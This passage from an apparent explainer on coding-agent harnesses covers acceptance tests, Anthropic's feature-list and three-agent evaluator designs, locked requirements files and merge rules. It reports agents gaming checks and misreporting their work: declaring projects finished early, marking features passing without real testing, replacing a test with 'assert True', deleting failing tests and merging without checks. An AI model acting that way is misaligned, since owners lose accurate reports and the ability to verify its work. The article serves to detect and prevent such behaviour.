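5. It fills in a table that links each criterion to the code and the test that support it.

For the example service, one row of the table would link the claim "refuses requests above RATE_LIMIT" to the limiter's code and to the test that sets RATE_LIMIT to 20 and sends 21 requests.

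The third step rejects weak tests, such as one that only checks for a reply to a single request, because they pass before anyone has built a limiter. The 21-request test fails both on a service with no limiter and on the RateLimiter stub. The reason for the failure matters because a test with the wrong web address would fail too.

Pandey reports that the workflow produced a small feature in six commits, with more than 4,500 passing tests and evidence for every criterion. Most of those tests presumably existed already. He doesn't compare the result with the same feature built in the usual way.

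A large number of tests doesn't support a claim if none of them covers it. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (2026) describes a developer who told Claude to write tests for every new behaviour. Claude wrote 154 tests, but none exercised the app's core function. A user of the coding tool Cursor lists similar failures in *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*. The agent settled for checking that files existed when the requirement was working behaviour, and for one allowed request that succeeded when the requirement was that security be enforced.

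Some features are easier to check by eye than with an automated test. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026) describes a developer who picks the tasks that matter, such as submitting a form, and has the agent carry them out in a browser, taking a screenshot at each step. He then judges the screenshots himself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### A feature list in which everything starts as failing

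Tests attached to claims don't help with a feature that the agent has forgotten to build. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this problem when Claude tried to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Claude tended to attempt the whole app at once, run out of context and leave features half-built and undocumented. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, look at the progress so far and declare the job done.

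Anthropic's solution, published in November 2025, begins with a special prompt for the first session. The agent writes a script that starts the app, a progress log and a list of every feature the finished app needs. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features. Each one is a record in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and each starts with "passes" set to false. A record for the rate limiter might look like this:

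```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "The service refuses requests above RATE_LIMIT",
  "steps": [
    "Start the service with RATE_LIMIT=20",
    "Send 21 requests within one minute",
    "Verify that the service refuses the 21st"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Such a list is a specification with a status on each item, and no item counts as built until somebody changes its status. The agent reads the list at the start of every session, so it sees that the limiter is missing. Without the list, it could learn this only by noticing that the code has no limiter.

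In each later session, the agent reads the log, the project's history and the list, starts the app and checks that its basic functions still work. It then picks one unfinished feature, builds it, tests it, sets "passes" to true and commits the change. The agent may change only the "passes" field in the list. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) quotes the prompt's instruction that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

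Anthropic chose JSON after finding that Claude was less likely to improperly overwrite JSON than Markdown, the format of most READMEs. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) points out that using JSON doesn't by itself prevent such edits.

This approach is weak because the agent grades its own work. Anthropic found that Claude would mark a feature as passing after running a few unit tests or sending the server a request, without noticing that the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic says results improved dramatically when Claude was told to test everything through a browser, as a person would, but ZenML notes that Anthropic's account contains no measurements. Claude also couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through the browser tool, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

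A stricter version would let the agent read the list but not write to it. The harness would run the steps as a test and set "passes" from the result. A script could then build the README's feature list from the records that pass, so the sentence about RATE_LIMIT would appear only after the service had rejected the 21st request.

The routine is slow. *autonomous coding*, a published implementation, creates 200 test cases by default, and each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, the full set would take 17 to 50 hours. Its documentation suggests 20 to 50 features for a quicker run, and the example service would need fewer.

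### A separate agent that tries the software

In March 2026 Anthropic published a design in which one agent builds and another judges. According to Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, agents that grade their own work tend to praise it even when it is plainly mediocre. The newer design has three roles:

- **Planner:** expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It leaves out technical detail, so that an early technical mistake doesn't spread through the project.
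- **Generator:** builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- **Evaluator:** uses the running app through an automated browser, checks the server and the database, and grades the sprint. A score below the threshold on any criterion fails it.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. One agreement, for the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria.

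| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | One | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appear but ignore the controls |
| Game maker | Three | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with rough physics |
| Music production app | Three, without sprints | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Core functions work |

The evaluator found faults that a search for names would miss. The game maker was supposed to fill the rectangle the user dragged the mouse across. A function called fillRectangle existed, but it didn't run properly when the user released the button, so the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended.

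Comparing the two game makers doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because Anthropic reports only one run of each. The second run also cost more than 20 times as much as the first, and its planner turned the request into 16 features. Prabaker and Wilson's talk presents the three-agent run as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an app.

A separate evaluator also needs tuning. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and revised its prompt. It still missed bugs in features it hadn't tried thoroughly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) notes that people still have to calibrate the scoring and check its quality.

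For the music app, Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the app after each long round of building. In the first check, the evaluator found that several central features were only for display. Users could see clips on the timeline but couldn't drag them, although the specification required it. In the second check, it found that the record button captured no sound.

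The three checks for gaps cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, while the two rounds of building to close them after the first check cost $42.77. If Anthropic had only wanted an accurate README, it could have stopped after the first check, having spent about $75, and listed the missing features as unbuilt.

Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead otherwise. Current agents can easily write a rate limiter for a small service, so one good test is probably a better choice than an evaluator.

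The planner creates a risk of its own because Anthropic told it to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features. A planner with such instructions might add a rate limit that nobody wants, and the other two agents would then treat it as a requirement. The owner should read the specification before building starts.

### Keeping requirements where agents can't change them

When an agent silently edits a document to match the code, it drops a requirement that nobody decided to drop. The remedy is to keep wishes and facts apart, as Jackson advises. In the example, REQUIREMENTS.md would list what the service must do, and README.md would describe what it does now. An agent could then delete the false sentence from the README without losing the owner's request, which would remain in REQUIREMENTS.md.

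Some tests should be treated as part of the requirements, because an agent can lower a requirement by weakening its test. In one case from *Respect the Spec*, the model Claude Sonnet couldn't fix a failing test, so it replaced the test's contents with "assert True", a line that always passes. In another, it got around a technical restriction by renaming part of a public function's output, a change that would break any program that used the old name. The post therefore treats checking that an agent hasn't changed the specification as one of the main purposes of code review.

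A sensible compromise is to lock only the acceptance tests, which show that a requirement is met. Agents need to be able to edit the other test files so they can add tests for new features and update old ones.

The owner also shouldn't have to answer every question. The first version of Pandey's workflow sent nearly all of them to engineers, who then had to look things up for the agents. He now separates lookup, which the agent can do from the code or its history, from judgement, which needs a person. For example, an agent can check whether any code reads RATE_LIMIT, but it has to ask the owner whether they still want a limit, unless the answer is in the project's records.

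In the feature Pandey describes, users could remove the link between a property and a data field. A person was asked whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part of it. The team chose to clear the whole value, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow revised the success criteria and tests before coding continued. If the agent had resolved the contradiction by itself, the code, tests and specification might have been consistent with one another but wrong.

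An approved specification can still change. Prabaker and Wilson report that the long feature lists in Anthropic's earlier harness could commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. An agent that discovers such a mistake should propose the correction in a pull request that contains nothing else, so the owner can't miss the changed line. Technical details can go in a separate document that agents update as they work, which preserves much of what supporters of living specifications want.

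### An instruction for the agent

The example project could put this in its AGENTS.md file:

> README.md describes what the service does now. REQUIREMENTS.md lists what the owner wants, and only the owner approves changes to it. Before you describe a feature in the README, run its acceptance test. If a document and the code disagree, report the conflict and ask which should change before you edit either. If nobody answers, mark the feature "not built yet" in the README and leave the requirement alone, because falsely claiming that a feature exists is a bigger problem than not having it.

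The instruction names the requirements file without copying from it, since a copy could go out of date. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises keeping instruction files short and pointing to a reliable source for the details.

The last sentence ranks two bad outcomes, an idea taken from *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026). The developer's agent had removed failing tests, and he had found that models follow "Don't" and "Never" rules badly. He then added a line to his instruction file saying that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test, and had no further trouble. This is one developer's experience, and he doesn't report retrying the project without the line.

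The request to report conflicts has better, though indirect, support. Xu and Wu's agents mostly followed the code after a one-sentence instruction to follow it and report any conflict. Always following the code would be wrong for a requirement that nobody has built yet, so the instruction above leaves the decision to the owner. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, letting models flag a task for a person also reduced cheating, though much more for some models than for others.

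Agents may still ignore the instruction. IT Brew's *How to guide a coding agent* cites research from ETH Zurich concluding that such files have "only marginal effect on agent behavior". This seems to conflict with Xu and Wu's results. Perhaps a file can determine which of two conventions an agent follows but have little effect on its work overall.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* tested the parts of an improved harness separately. The new tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) each improved results on their own, while the new system prompt alone made them worse. The experiment didn't test documentation, but it fits the advice in *Five Harness Anti-Patterns That Quietly Sabotage Coding Agents* to build confirmation steps into the tools, where the model can't skip them. For example, the file-editing tool could block changes to REQUIREMENTS.md until the owner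 approves them.

### A merge rule

A rule about merging works even when the agent has ignored its instructions, because it applies to the finished pull request:

> A pull request can be merged only if:
>
> 1. the acceptance test for every feature listed in the README has run on the latest commit and passed;
> 2. the owner has approved any change to REQUIREMENTS.md or to an acceptance test;
> 3. the description names every feature claim that the pull request removes or weakens, and gives the reason for each.

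A pull request fails the first condition if it adds the RATE_LIMIT sentence alone or with only a stub. An agent can still delete the sentence from the README, but the third condition doesn't allow it to describe the change only as "Update README". A program can help by listing the deleted lines. The agent needs the owner's approval to drop the requirement as well.

A merge rule should name the checks that must have run and treat a missing result as a failure. The developer whose agent wrote 154 tests also found pull requests that the agent had merged with no completed checks. The project's protection rules allowed this because there was no check to wait for when the agent merged them. The agent also needs its own account so that it can't give the owner's approval itself.

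This review takes time, but a person is needed only for the second and third conditions, and only when a pull request touches a requirement or removes a claim. Pandey's workflow interrupted people once during one piece of work and not at all during another. A developer at Flexcompute says that over three months he went from reading every line of an agent's output to starting many sessions by asking what to work on next. He credits automatic checks that guaranteed a minimum quality. But somebody had to build each check after seeing a failure, so part of the time saved on review went into building the checks.

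The first condition covers only claims that somebody has linked to a test. If an agent writes in the security guide that the code has rate limiting when it doesn't, and nobody has linked that claim to a test, no test fails. A detector like READU could look for such sentences in the commit that adds them, though such tools make errors. Otherwise, a reviewer has to read the changed documentation and check which test demonstrates each new claim.
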